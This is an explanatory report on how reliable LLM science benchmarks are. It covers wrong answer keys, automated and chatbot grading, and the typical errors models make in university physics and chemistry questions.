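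Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, ran their own check and got lower numbers than FutureHouse. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the exam's answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The rate rises to 25% if one reviewer's objection is enough to count an answer as disputed. So part of the gap between the two groups' estimates comes from differences over how much doubt should disqualify an answer.

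Estimates for the physics questions differ even more. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or unphysical reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions that its authors reviewed closely. The Yale reviewers faulted 86 of 202, or 43%, but they also counted ambiguous questions and missing assumptions, which explains at least some of the difference.

The largest re-check, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions. It passed 668 as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the repairs were to the worked solution, which plays no part in grading, so it does not follow that three quarters of the keys are wrong. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, 38% had a wrong answer. In physics, reviewers could not decide whether most of the answers were right, which may be another reason the physics estimates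 are so far apart.

On text questions, the corrections raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 33.4% to 43.3%. On the questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the wording or the answer, its accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. All the authors work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, but models from other companies gained about as much as Qwen.

These rates should not be applied to undergraduate tests, because contributors to the exam had to submit questions that leading models got wrong. A question with a wrong key almost always passes that filter. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and that the models fail all of those and 10% of the 950 sound ones. The filter keeps 50 bad questions and 95 good ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 34%. Reviewers could have caught many of the wrong keys, but Phan and colleagues did not require them to check an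 answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

*MMLU-Pro* and *SuperGPQA* also filtered out questions that models answered easily, so they probably have a larger share of wrong keys than their source material did. The source material can be poor as well, as in *UGPhysics*, which had 18 bad questions in 100.

### Finding bad questions from response patterns

Expert review is slow, but the answers of many models can show where to look first. The simplest method is to reread every question that almost all models get "wrong". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this for four statistics exams, checking the original exam papers for any multiple-choice question that no model, or only one, had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. The other low-scoring questions were hard, or relied on a picture or another question.

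Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use the pattern of answers in more detail. Item response theory is a set of statistical models that psychologists developed for exams taken by people. Land and Bikel write the chance that a model of ability θ matches the key as

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the difficulty of the question, a sets how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, c is the chance of a match for very weak models, and d is the chance for very strong ones. On a sound question d should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models are less likely to match it, and d is close to 0. Land and Bikel fit the formula to each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flag the question if the second version fits better.

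They applied this to 114 models and about 21,000 questions, most of them from tests of how well models judge other models' answers. Among the 200 questions with the strongest signal, 95% had wrong labels according to GPT-5.4, another language model, which was used because people could not review so many questions. GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes as the models that produced the pattern. The method also did only slightly better than ranking the questions by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key, which gave 91.5%.

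GPQA Diamond was the only expert-written science test in the collection. The method flagged six of the 165 GPQA questions that Land and Bikel used. In one, about the amount of silicon in two stars, the key is a ratio of about 12.6, while the leading alternative among the models is 3.9. Land and Bikel could not judge such questions themselves and assumed that all the GPQA keys were correct, so they counted the six as false alarms. Some of those keys may be wrong, but strong models can also agree on a tempting wrong answer. The response pattern is the same in both cases, so only someone who knows the subject can tell which is correct.

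Wrong keys also spread from one test to another. JudgeBench, which tests models as graders, takes the keys for its knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, and the method flagged 14% of those questions. Land and Bikel traced errors of this kind to the source test, whose makers set the labels at release. Later users copied those labels unchanged.

### Programs, models and people as graders

A program that follows fixed rules is cheap and gives the same mark every time, but it can be very poor at recognising equivalent answers. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics both use such programs. The Yale reviewers examined 130 rejections on these two sets and found that 88 (68%) were of correct answers to sound questions. In one PRISM-Physics case, about a diver entering water, the program gave zero to an answer whose four parts all agreed with the key. The visible differences were trivial, such as x(t) instead of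 x for the diver's depth.

Graders that include a language model did much better. *UGPhysics* combines fixed rules with a model, and *Humanity's Last Exam* uses a model alone. Only 7 of 120 rejections (6%) on these sets were grader errors. In one, the grader rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's formula for the force between the ends of a polymer. The formula included a minus sign to show attraction and a factor that tends to 1 in the limit the question specified, so it agreed with the key in that limit.

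A better grader does not help when the answer key is wrong. The model that grades Humanity's Last Exam is instructed to decide whether a response matches the reference answer, without trying to solve the problem. A grader that follows these instructions will reject a correct answer whenever the key is wrong.

Full written solutions are harder to mark because the grader must decide what an incomplete or partly wrong argument is worth. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, tested chatbots on this task at University College London (UCL). They gave the chatbots the official mark scheme and three GPT-4o answers to each of 18 university physics questions, which human markers had already graded. The table shows the mark each chatbot would typically award to a solution that a human had marked at 0% or 50%, based on straight lines the researchers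 fitted to the marks.

| Chatbot as marker | Date of marking | Human mark 0% | Human mark 50% | Average gap from human mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | March 2025 | 88% | 94% | 19.1 points |
| GPT-4o | March 2025 | 79% | 90% | 19.1 points |
| o3-mini-high | March 2025 | 31% | 66% | 11.3 points |
| GPT-5.1 | January 2026 | 31% | 65% | 9.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | January 2026 | 2% | 50% | 9.5 points |
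| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2026 | 10% | 55% | 7.6 points |

Most of the early models gave high marks to almost everything. On one electromagnetism question, GPT-4o's marks were 89 percentage points above the human marks. It was even more lenient without the mark scheme, when its typical mark for a worthless solution was an estimated 92%. The later models followed the human marks much more closely, although GPT-5.1 was still about as lenient with weak solutions as o3-mini-high was ten months earlier.

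Part of the improvement may be due to a change in method. In March 2025 each chatbot marked three solutions to a question together, and Donaldson and colleagues suspect that the first solution influenced the marks for the other two. In January 2026 the chatbots marked every solution separately. The sample is also small, and it contains only one model's mistakes, which may differ from those of students.

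The newer models still had difficulty awarding partial credit. In a further test with handwritten solutions, most of the chatbots' marks for fully correct work nearly matched the human marks, but their marks for flawed work did not. One flawed solution used 0.16 metres instead of 0.15 for the separation of two charged plates. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a slip and gave 4 marks out of 5, while the human marker gave 1. When a solution to a relativity problem left out a required step, every chatbot gave the same 7 marks out of 13.

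Human marking can also distort scores. The UCL markers gave no credit for a correct final value that rested on faulty reasoning. Under their mark scheme, chatbots also lost marks for not stating that light is an electromagnetic wave, which Donaldson and colleagues attribute to the scheme rather than the chatbots' physics. They add that another human might well have marked the plate-separation answer differently. An average gap of 8 to 10 points from one set of human marks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far two human markers would differ on the same solutions.

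## Where errors occur in physics

Donaldson and colleagues at UCL had chatbots answer exam questions before using the chatbots as markers. They chose 30 university questions, ten each in classical mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics. In each subject, two questions call for a written explanation and eight for a calculation. The researchers entered every question three times through each chatbot's ordinary web page, starting a new conversation each time. Their prompt listed the marks available and told the chatbot to work step by step. They marked the answers by hand and accepted any valid method, but again gave no credit for a correct value that rested on wrong steps.

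The first round ran from November 2024 to February 2025. The second ran in November and December 2025 and used only 18 of the questions, six per subject. The researchers also recalculated the older models' scores on those 18 questions, so the scores can be compared fairly.

| Model | Date of testing | Questions | Mechanics | Electromagnetism | Quantum mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Late 2024 | 30 | 85% | 56% | 85% |
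| GPT-4o | Late 2024 | 18 | 83% | 59% | 87% |
| o1 | Late 2024 | 18 | 91% | 80% | 96% |
| o3-mini-high | Early 2025 | 18 | 99% | 92% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Early 2025 | 18 | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| GPT-5.1 | Late 2025 | 18 | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 18 | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Late 2025 | 18 | 100% | 97% | 98% |

GPT-4o's first row and GPT-5.1's row use different question sets, but GPT-4o's adjusted row leads to much the same conclusion. On the 18 shared questions, GPT-4o earned 372 of the 483 marks available over three attempts (77%), and GPT-5.1 earned 478 (99%). By February 2025, o3-mini-high had already earned 466 marks (96%), so most of the improvement came early.

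The question set is saturated. The older scores may be slightly too high because, in the first round, the researchers marked one of the three answers in full and only scanned the other two, unless they noticed a mistake. The questions come from an earlier UCL project with a paper from 2025, so some may have been in the newer models' training data.

### Directions, signs and forces

The models from 2024 and early 2025 tended to lose marks on the same few questions. In one, a long straight wire carries a current I downwards, and a square loop of side L lies a distance d to its right. The loop moves away from the wire at speed v, and the task is to find the induced voltage and the direction of the induced current.

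1. The magnetic field at a distance r from the wire is μ₀I/(2πr), where μ₀ is a constant. Adding this up over the loop gives a magnetic flux of (μ₀IL/2π) ln((d + L)/d).
2. The flux falls as the loop moves away, which induces a voltage of μ₀IL²v/(2πd(d + L)).
3. The right-hand rule gives the direction of the field. With the thumb pointing down along the current, the fingers curl so that the field at the loop points out of the page.
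4. The induced current opposes the loss of flux, so its own field inside the loop must also point out of the page. The current therefore flows counterclockwise.

Almost every model in the first round got exactly 10 of the 11 marks on all three attempts. These models calculated the flux correctly but lost the last mark on the direction of the current. Guessing between the two possible directions would be right about half the time, so such consistent failure suggests a systematic mistake. A wrong mark scheme would produce the same pattern, and the paper includes the question but not the official answer. The models of late 2025 got this mark on only some attempts.

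Another question is about a particle that decays into two photons, one travelling forwards and one backwards. The particle has a mass of 10 GeV/c² and moves at 0.8 times the speed of light (β = 0.8). For an observer moving with the particle, each photon has an energy of 5 GeV. In the laboratory, the forward photon has an energy of 5 GeV × γ(1 + β) = 15 GeV and the backward one 5 GeV × γ(1 − β) ≈ 1.67 GeV, where γ = 1/√(1 − β²) = 5/3.

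Early models consistently used the standard Lorentz transformation, which converts from the laboratory frame to the moving observer's, when they needed its inverse. The two differ in the sign of β, so this mistake swaps the photons' energies. A student could catch the error by noticing that the photons' combined momentum points backwards even though the original particle was moving forwards. A grader that looked only for the two numbers might miss it.

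A go-kart question requires the balancing of several forces. On a circular track of radius R, banked at an angle φ, the kart's weight, the push of the track and friction must together produce the inward acceleration. At the highest safe speed friction acts down the slope, because the kart is about to slide outwards. At the lowest safe speed it acts up the slope. If μ is the coefficient of friction and g the acceleration due to gravity, the limits are

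v²max = Rg(sin φ + μ cos φ)/(cos φ − μ sin φ) and

v²min = Rg(sin φ − μ cos φ)/(cos φ + μ sin φ).

Models regularly failed this question until DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini-high in early 2025. The question gives the expected formula for v²max − v²min, so a model can make its last line match despite an earlier mistake. Under the UCL marking rule, such an answer cannot earn full marks.

Donaldson and colleagues believe that models make errors with directions because text tokens (the pieces of words that models process) represent rotation and handedness poorly. They suggest that models tend to use the standard Lorentz transformation because it is much more common in physics texts than the inverse. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested neither. The first could be tested by restating the loop question in x, y and z coordinates, where algebra replaces the right-hand rule, and seeing whether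 the error disappears.

### Questions that depend on a figure

Six of the 30 UCL questions came with a figure, but the text alone was enough to solve five of them, including the one about the loop. The sixth asks for the current through an ammeter and the energy that a 12-volt battery delivers in four seconds, but only the figure shows how the parts of the circuit are connected.

The four models released by December 2024 scored between 12% and 15% on this question. They invented junctions or put resistors on the wrong branches, and so analysed the wrong circuit. It is unclear whether each model received the diagram, because the paper describes this round as text-only in one place but says in another that o3-mini-high read the diagram on some attempts. If the diagram was missing, the test is at fault, because the question has no definite answer without it. Even so, a good response would have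 pointed out that it was missing.

The researchers left the circuit and go-kart questions out of the shorter set, so the near-perfect scores of late 2025 do not cover them. The choice of questions affected some models' scores. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 89% on the original ten electromagnetism questions and 97% on the six that remained.

To test directly how well chatbots read figures, Donaldson and colleagues wrote 15 new questions that cannot be answered without the diagram. In late 2025 Gemini 3 Pro scored 100% in mechanics and electromagnetism and 96% in quantum mechanics. GPT-5.1 scored between 94% and 96% in the three subjects, and GPT-4o between 81% and 87%. Gemini 3 Pro earned full marks on one question that was a redrawn version of the circuit problem, while GPT-5.1 still made small mistakes about the layout.

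Another figure shows a horizontal force on a 25-kilogram box that rests on a slope. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes treated the force as parallel to the slope, which the researchers regard as the standard arrangement in written problems. With a slope of 40° and a friction coefficient of 0.2, the greatest force that leaves the box at rest is about 306 newtons if it is horizontal, but only 195 if it is parallel to the slope. A chatbot may make the same mistake when a student types in such a problem without giving the direction of the force.

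Figures also help to explain a much lower score from 2025. FirstPrinciples' *AI faces a tough physics exam* (2025) reported that the best models answered only about one in three undergraduate questions correctly. The models were tested on *PhysUniBench* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 3,304 questions, each with an image. It leaves out questions that one model solved easily, which also lowers scores. In a version revised in February 2026, GPT-5.2 answers 60% of the open-ended questions correctly, but scores from the two versions are not comparable. GPT-4o's score on open-ended quantum mechanics questions is 6% in the 2025 report and 41% in the revision, which suggests that the questions or the grading changed.

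### A conceptual test that was not online

A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test of understanding rather than calculation, and its wrong options often match common misconceptions. Many of these tests have been online for years, so models may have been trained on the answers. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using 21 questions on relative motion that had not yet appeared online.

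Three models answered each question 30 times between December 20, 2025 and January 10, 2026. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% and Gemini 3 Pro 89%. GPT-5.2 averaged 73% with its reasoning switched off and scored 85% to 86% with it on. The average for 267 first-year physics students was 62%.

The models received each question as a screenshot, often with a hand-drawn picture, so these are not text-only scores. Tufino and colleagues had the models describe the picture before solving the problem, which let them separate errors in reading the picture from errors in physics, at least as far as the descriptions show.

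In one question, a drone flies across a river while Alice travels along the river in a boat and Roberto watches from a bridge. The task is to compare the drone's speed relative to Alice with its speed relative to Roberto. The picture shows the drone flying straight across, at right angles to the boat's motion. If the drone moves at speed u and the boat at speed w, the drone's speed is u relative to Roberto and √(u² + w²) relative to Alice, which is always greater.

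All 30 times, GPT-5.2 answered that the comparison is impossible without knowing the speeds. It misread the drone's path as slanting in the direction of the boat's motion, and its answer would be correct for such a path. The written question gives the path only as running from point P to point Q on the opposite bank. Without the picture, "impossible to determine" would be the right answer, but a text-only test that kept the original answer key would mark it wrong.

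The researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2's reasoning set to medium and to high. The table shows its accuracy on five of the questions where it did worst without reasoning.

| Question | Main source of errors | No reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum in free fall | Physics | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Orbital motion | Physics | 43% | 97% | 93% |
| Liquid on a frictionless slope | Picture | 7% | 60% | 90% |
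| Liquid on a slope with friction | Picture | 3% | 23% | 13% |
| Drone and boat | Picture | 0% | 7% | 13% |

Reasoning almost eliminated the physics errors but often failed to correct a misread picture. The pendulum question shows a physics error that reasoning corrected. When a pendulum with a rigid rod is in free fall, gravity does not affect its motion relative to the support, so the pull of the rod keeps the weight moving in a circle at constant speed. In 12 of 30 attempts without reasoning, GPT-5.2 concluded that the weight would move in a straight line, then chose "parabolic" as the closest option.

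For a chatbot that receives only text, the relevant errors are those in physics, not those in reading pictures. Four questions on which GPT-5.2 mostly misread the picture account for about two thirds of the marks it lost when run without reasoning. Three such questions account for about nine tenths of the score gap between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. The overall scores are therefore a poor guide to how the models would compare on typed questions.

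A question's wording can also cause errors. The English translation of one question originally described a frame of reference fixed to an object as "comoving", a term with a special meaning in relativity. GPT-5.2 got this version wrong in 97% of attempts, although 87% of the students had answered the Italian original correctly. When the researchers replaced "comoving" with "attached", the model was right 80% of the time.

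When a model failed a question, it tended to choose the same wrong option each time, whereas students' wrong answers were spread over several options. The model's wrong option was often different from the students' most common one.

### Differences between topics and skills

*UGPhysics* is better suited to comparing topics because it has thousands of questions and no figures. However, its published results by topic are from February 2025, when the best model tested, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored only 50% overall. The table gives three models' scores on the English questions.

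| Model | Mechanics and thermodynamics | Electromagnetism | Modern physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 48.5% | 43.6% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 43.2% | 42.9% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 36.4% | 42.8% |

All three did best in modern physics, which includes quantum and atomic physics. GPT-4o scored less than a point lower in electromagnetism than in mechanics and thermodynamics, whereas in the first round at UCL it scored 30 points lower in electromagnetism than in mechanics. The large gap at UCL therefore probably reflects those ten questions, one of which depended on a figure, more than a general weakness in electromagnetism.

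Among the 13 subjects, eight strong models scored highest on average in semiconductor physics (27%) and atomic physics (23%), and lowest in theoretical mechanics (14%), which covers the more abstract Lagrangian and Hamiltonian methods. These averages look too low, since the eight best overall scores in the same study range from 32% to 50%. The order of the subjects is probably more reliable than the percentages.

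The models also did well on questions that need only recall and poorly on mathematical derivations. Part of this difference may come from the test's length limit, which may have cut off some long derivations. Most models could write no more than 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 English words), and reasoning models could write twice that.

When people examined 100 of o1-mini's wrong answers, the most common faults were flawed reasoning, missing knowledge and misapplied laws, rather than arithmetic. *PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on olympiad problems with diagrams, which are harder than undergraduate work. Of 100 wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.6, 31% involved misjudging the physical situation, 25% misapplying a law, 18% algebraic mistakes and only 6% purely numerical ones. In one case the model took "rope tension is zero" to mean that the whole system was in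 free fall, and missed one of the two solutions.

*UGPhysics* treats its answer key as correct in both its results by topic and its error types. The Yale audit found faults in at least 18 of 100 sampled questions, and such faults may be more common in some subjects than in others. The audit does not break down its corrected scores by subject, so they do not show which topics remain difficult for newer models.

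### Questions that GPT-5.6-Sol keeps missing

After correcting the tests, Ansari and colleagues looked for patterns in GPT-5.6-Sol's remaining errors by examining 45 questions on which it gave at most one accepted answer in four attempts. Thirty are from the three sets that experts wrote from scratch, which are well above undergraduate level, and only six are from *UGPhysics*. They describe three common mistakes but do not count how often each occurs.

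The first type of error is to answer a related question instead of the one asked. One problem is about vacuum diagrams, which physicists use to organise calculations in quantum field theory. Each diagram has a symmetry factor, and the task is to add these factors. GPT-5.6-Sol found the correct factors, 48, 16 and 128, in all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals, 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128, and gave about 0.09 instead of 192. Physicists normally need the reciprocals, because a diagram's contribution is divided by its symmetry factor, so the model may have answered the more familiar question. It made a similar mistake in a problem about light passing through two slits, using a wavelength that the question explicitly excludes.

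GPT-5.6-Sol also overlooks cases that the question allows. In a problem about electrons on a lattice, it accepted the claim that the system is superconducting, which is true for only part of the range the question covers. The hopping rate, which measures how easily electrons move between sites, can be zero. Electrons can still form pairs in that case, but they cannot move between sites, so there is no superconductivity. A student can check for this mistake by trying the extreme values of each quantity, such as zero friction or zero mass.

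The third mistake is to use a valid result outside the conditions in which it holds. When a projectile explodes in mid-air, the centre of mass of the fragments continues along the original path as long as gravity is the only outside force. In the simplest textbook version, the explosion pushes two fragments apart horizontally, so they land at the same moment and their landing points show where the centre of mass comes down. If the explosion throws one fragment upwards, it lands later than the other, and the average of the two landing points need not lie on the path of the centre of mass. In all four attempts at such a problem, GPT-5.6-Sol applied the centre-of-mass argument to the landing points even though the fragments could land at different times.

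This problem comes from Humanity's Last Exam, but the physics is first-year mechanics. The early models made a similar mistake when they used a Lorentz transformation that was correct but did not fit the situation. Such errors are hard for a student to notice because each formula looks familiar and the algebra may be flawless. A student can check the answer by identifying the conditions each formula requires and seeing whether the problem meets them.

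## Where errors occur in chemistry

The answer to a chemistry question is often a molecule, whereas physics answers are usually numbers or formulas that a chatbot can type. Chemists normally draw molecules as structural formulas, which show how the atoms connect, but a text-based chatbot has to write the same information as a name or a string of characters. It can therefore work out the right product of a reaction and still lose the mark by writing it incorrectly.

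### Lactic acid as a name and as a string

Lactic acid, the compound that makes milk sour, is a chain of three carbon atoms. One end is a methyl group (CH₃), the other is an acid group (COOH), and the middle carbon carries a hydrogen atom and a hydroxyl group (OH). Its systematic name under the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) is 2-hydroxypropanoic acid. "Propan" stands for three carbons, "oic acid" for the acid group, and "2-hydroxy" for an OH group on the second carbon.

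SMILES notation represents a molecule's structure as a line of characters. Lactic acid, for example, is CC(O)C(=O)O. Each letter is an atom, and the reader fills in most of the hydrogens. Parentheses enclose a side branch, and the equals sign is a double bond. Digits show where a ring closes, so C1CCCCC1 is a ring of six carbons.

The four groups on the middle carbon are all different, so they can be arranged around it in two ways that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. The two forms are written C[C@H](O)C(=O)O and C[C@@H](O)C(=O)O. The symbol @ means that, seen from the group before the carbon in the string, the remaining groups run anticlockwise in the order they are written, and @@ means that they run clockwise.

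Systematic names label the two forms R and S, but by a different rule. A chemist ranks the four groups, mainly by atomic number, which for lactic acid gives the order OH, COOH, CH₃, H. With the lowest-ranked group pointing away from the viewer, the other three run clockwise from highest to lowest in the R form and anticlockwise in the S form. The first string above is the S form, and so is C[C@@H](C(=O)O)O, because the last two groups have also swapped places. A chatbot that treats @ as S and @@ as R will therefore often be wrong.

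*MolecularIQ* (2026) includes an answer in which a model seems to have taken this shortcut. The model was asked to list the R centres in a larger molecule and found four of the five. According to the published assessment of its reasoning, the model relied on the @ symbols instead of ranking the groups.

### Naming molecules and writing their structures

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ChemInsight*, gave ten models from 2025 two sets of chemistry questions and collected eight answers to each question. One set has 50 single-step questions and is closer to ordinary coursework than the other. The reasoning models scored about 90% on the 20 questions in this set about how a compound's structure determines its properties, and the other models scored about 76%.

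The remaining 30 questions are about structures, and the models did much worse on them. Their accuracy ranged from 44.5% to 78.8% when converting common names to systematic names, and from 29.4% to 56.6% when converting common names to SMILES. These conversions are hard because a small error can turn one compound into another. Quinine's systematic name, for example, is (R)-(6-methoxyquinolin-4-yl)((2S,4S,8R)-8-vinylquinuclidin-2-yl)methanol, and a single wrong letter or number can make it the name of a different compound. The percentages are rough because there are so few questions. If each task has 15 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 13 points.

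A question that starts from a common name also tests whether the model remembers the compound. In *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026) avoided this by giving the model the full structure in one format and having it rewrite the structure in another. They used 9,201 molecules, each with 10 to 30 non-hydrogen atoms. PubChem, a public database, added them after the release of GPT-5, the strongest model in the study. One format was a plain list of atoms and bonds, which the researchers designed for language models.

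| Given | To write | GPT-5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SMILES | Atom list | 92.3% |
| Systematic name | Atom list | 71.0% |
| Atom list | Systematic name | 50.3% |
| Atom list | SMILES | 48.3% |
| Systematic name | SMILES | 43.7% |
| SMILES | Systematic name | 43.5% |

GPT-5 could usually read SMILES but had trouble writing it. Given a systematic name, it got 71% of the molecules right when it answered with an atom list but only 44% when it answered in SMILES, so many of the SMILES errors came from the notation. Most of the others came from misreading the name, especially for molecules with fused rings (rings that share a side). GPT-5 also had difficulty with fused rings when it had to invent a molecule that met a list of conditions. It succeeded 92% of the time with an atom list, 56% with a systematic name and 42% with SMILES.

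These figures probably understate what a chatbot can do with more time, because Runcie and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its "low" reasoning setting and without tools. But they also left out molecules with mirror-image forms, and including them would have made the task harder. Accuracy fell as molecules got larger, so it should be higher than these averages for small textbook molecules such as lactic acid.

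Weaker models can also make up parts of a structure. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to classify the errors that several models made on ten molecules and their descriptions. With SMILES, wrong molecular skeletons were a significant problem. The reasoning version of OLMo invented features in 16% of cases, compared with 31% for the ordinary version.

### Marking rules for names and strings

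Most molecules have many valid SMILES strings. Ethanol, for instance, can be written as CCO or OCC. A grader that compares strings will reject correct answers unless a program first converts them to a single standard form, called canonical SMILES. In *AI-driven ionic liquid discovery with unified chemical intelligence* (2025), experts marked answers about 50 ions by hand. GPT-5, without web access, gave the exact reference string only 28.7% of the time, but its string described the right structure 87.3% of the time. Exact matching would have rejected most of its correct answers. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem in *ChemInsight* by converting every string to canonical SMILES before comparing it with the key.

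Chatbots' scores on naming molecules may depend on how strictly the answers are marked. *Chem-R* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro got 1% of systematic names right when they had to match the reference exactly. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, accepted any name that the naming program OPSIN could turn back into the intended molecule. Under that rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other reasoning models scored between 29% and 44%. The two studies used different molecules, so the marking rule may not explain the whole gap.

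Which marking rule is fairer depends on the purpose of the question. The name "1-carboxyethanol" identifies lactic acid unambiguously, but it breaks the naming rule that an acid group takes priority over an alcohol group. A chemist who wants to know which compound a chatbot means could accept the name, but a lecturer teaching the naming rules would have to mark it wrong.

Naming follows fixed rules, so a program can do it far more reliably than a chatbot working unaided. *NISPO* (2026) describes such a program, written by OpenAI's coding system Codex running the model GPT-5.5. The program produced a name that OPSIN could convert back to the right structure for 98.1% of 103 million molecules, compared with 99.0% for an established commercial program. A language model that is poor at writing systematic names can therefore still build a tool that writes them well.

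### *ChemInsight*'s harder questions

The larger part of *ChemInsight* has 203 questions in 50 groups, mostly in organic chemistry. Hu and colleagues intended them to challenge chemistry majors at top-ranked universities and chose questions whose answers are not in databases or search engines, so most are harder than those on an ordinary course exam. Gemini 3 Pro earned 27.8% of the 262 points, GPT-5 21.5%, and the weakest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, 11.6%. Human experts earned 36.3%, but Hu and colleagues do not report how many took the test or how long they had.

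A second score, for depth, rewards a model for completing a whole group of linked questions. If a model earns S points in a group and completes a share ω of it, its depth score for the group is 2S sin³(πω/2). A model that completes half of a group gets only about 18% of the maximum. Gemini 3 Pro's overall depth score was 10.7%. This understates its performance, because only 23 of the 50 groups count towards depth, while the percentage is out of twice the points in all 50, so even a perfect set of answers would score well below 100%.

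Hu and colleagues conclude that understanding and writing SMILES is the main bottleneck for language models in chemistry. They report that differences on SMILES questions account for about 82% of the variance in the models' total scores. But this figure depends heavily on the choice of questions. Those that involve generating a structure carry 172 of the 262 points, and the models' scores on them ranged from 0.3% to 20.2%, so they were bound to account for most of the differences between the totals.

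On the other 90 points, which did not depend on writing a structure, the scores work out to about 48% for GPT-5, 42% for Gemini 3 Pro and 32% for DeepSeek-V3.1. So Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 comes entirely from the structure questions. All three models missed more than half of these 90 points, so notation cannot be their only problem.

On the structure questions, the chemistry may be a bigger problem than the notation. In one published example, the model must work out what iodosylbenzene and allyltrimethylsilane form with an acid catalyst. The answer is a benzene ring with an iodine atom and a three-carbon chain on adjacent carbons, or IC1=CC=CC=C1CC=C. The string is short, and the hard part is the chemistry. GPT-5 scored 7.8% on the structure questions. In the translation study, it wrote the correct SMILES for 48% of the molecules it received as atom lists. If it also miswrote half of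 the correct products it found in *ChemInsight*, it would have found the right product in only about one case in six. This is a crude estimate because the molecules and settings differ between the two studies, but it suggests that GPT-5 failed more often at the chemistry than at the notation.

Errors in the test may account for some of the lost points. In another published example, a gold catalyst helps a compound with a three-membered ring react with diphenyl sulfoxide. As printed, the two starting materials have 24 carbon atoms in total, but the product in the answer key has 25. The key contains a four-membered ring, so the question's writer probably meant to change the starting material and forgot. A model that answered the printed question correctly would be marked wrong. The error may be confined to the published example, but Hu and colleagues had experts cross-check the questions, and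 this example is one of only two question groups they print in full.

The rules for written explanations are also harsh. The grader, another language model, is instructed to give no marks to an answer that introduces a concept found in neither the question nor the reference answer, even if the concept is chemically correct. This particularly penalises long answers, and reasoning models may well write more than the reference answer contains.

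### Three-dimensional structure and spectra

*ChemInsight* also has a category for spatial thinking, which is relevant to mirror-image forms. Scores ranged from 12.7% to 20.7%, with GPT-5 highest. Reasoning seems to have helped very little. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 16.0% without reasoning, and the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 15.6% with it. On the structure questions, however, reasoning models clearly did better than the two models that answered without reasoning. Students have reason to be particularly careful with R and S labels and with questions about which face of a molecule a reagent attacks.

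Results for spectra are more encouraging. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) produces signals that depend on the surroundings of the hydrogen and carbon atoms in a molecule, and undergraduates learn to work out the molecule's structure from these signals. Runcie and colleagues (2025) gave models simulated NMR signals and the molecular formula as text, and had them answer in SMILES. For molecules with up to ten atoms other than hydrogen, the reasoning models found the right structure 73% to 94% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% for models without reasoning.

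The results were much worse for larger molecules. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at this task, solved 10 of 50 drug-like molecules, even though it also received two-dimensional spectra, which indicate which atoms are near each other. Real spectra would be harder because they contain noise and impurities, and someone has to read the numbers off the chart. But the results for small molecules show that reasoning models can write correct SMILES for simple ones.

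The same study included very basic tasks, such as counting the carbon atoms in a SMILES string. GPT-4o counted them correctly 4% of the time, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did so 70% to 92% of the time, depending on how much reasoning it did. An answer can therefore discuss a molecule plausibly but give the wrong molecular formula.

### Reaction mechanisms

A reaction mechanism is the sequence of steps by which one molecule turns into another. *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models* (Dang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FukuyamaBench, a test based on a Japanese workbook on organic mechanisms. The workbook has three levels, and the easiest, Set A, contains 78 problems on fundamental reactions. Set A is the closest to an undergraduate course, although students also use it to train for chemistry olympiads.

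The researchers set three tasks. In each, the model receives the reaction conditions and writes every molecule in SMILES. An answer counts as correct only if every required molecule matches the answer key.

| Task on Set A | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Give the next step | 34.5% | 49.8% |
| Give all the steps between a known start and a known product | 21.8% | 44.9% |
| Give all the steps and the product | 10.0% | 22.3% |
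| The same, with at least one of eight attempts correct | 19.2% | 39.7% |

Both models did about twice as well when they were given the final product, so a student who knows the product of a reaction would do well to include it in the question. Scores for whole pathways are low partly because every step must be right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right half of the time will get a whole three-step mechanism right only one time in eight.

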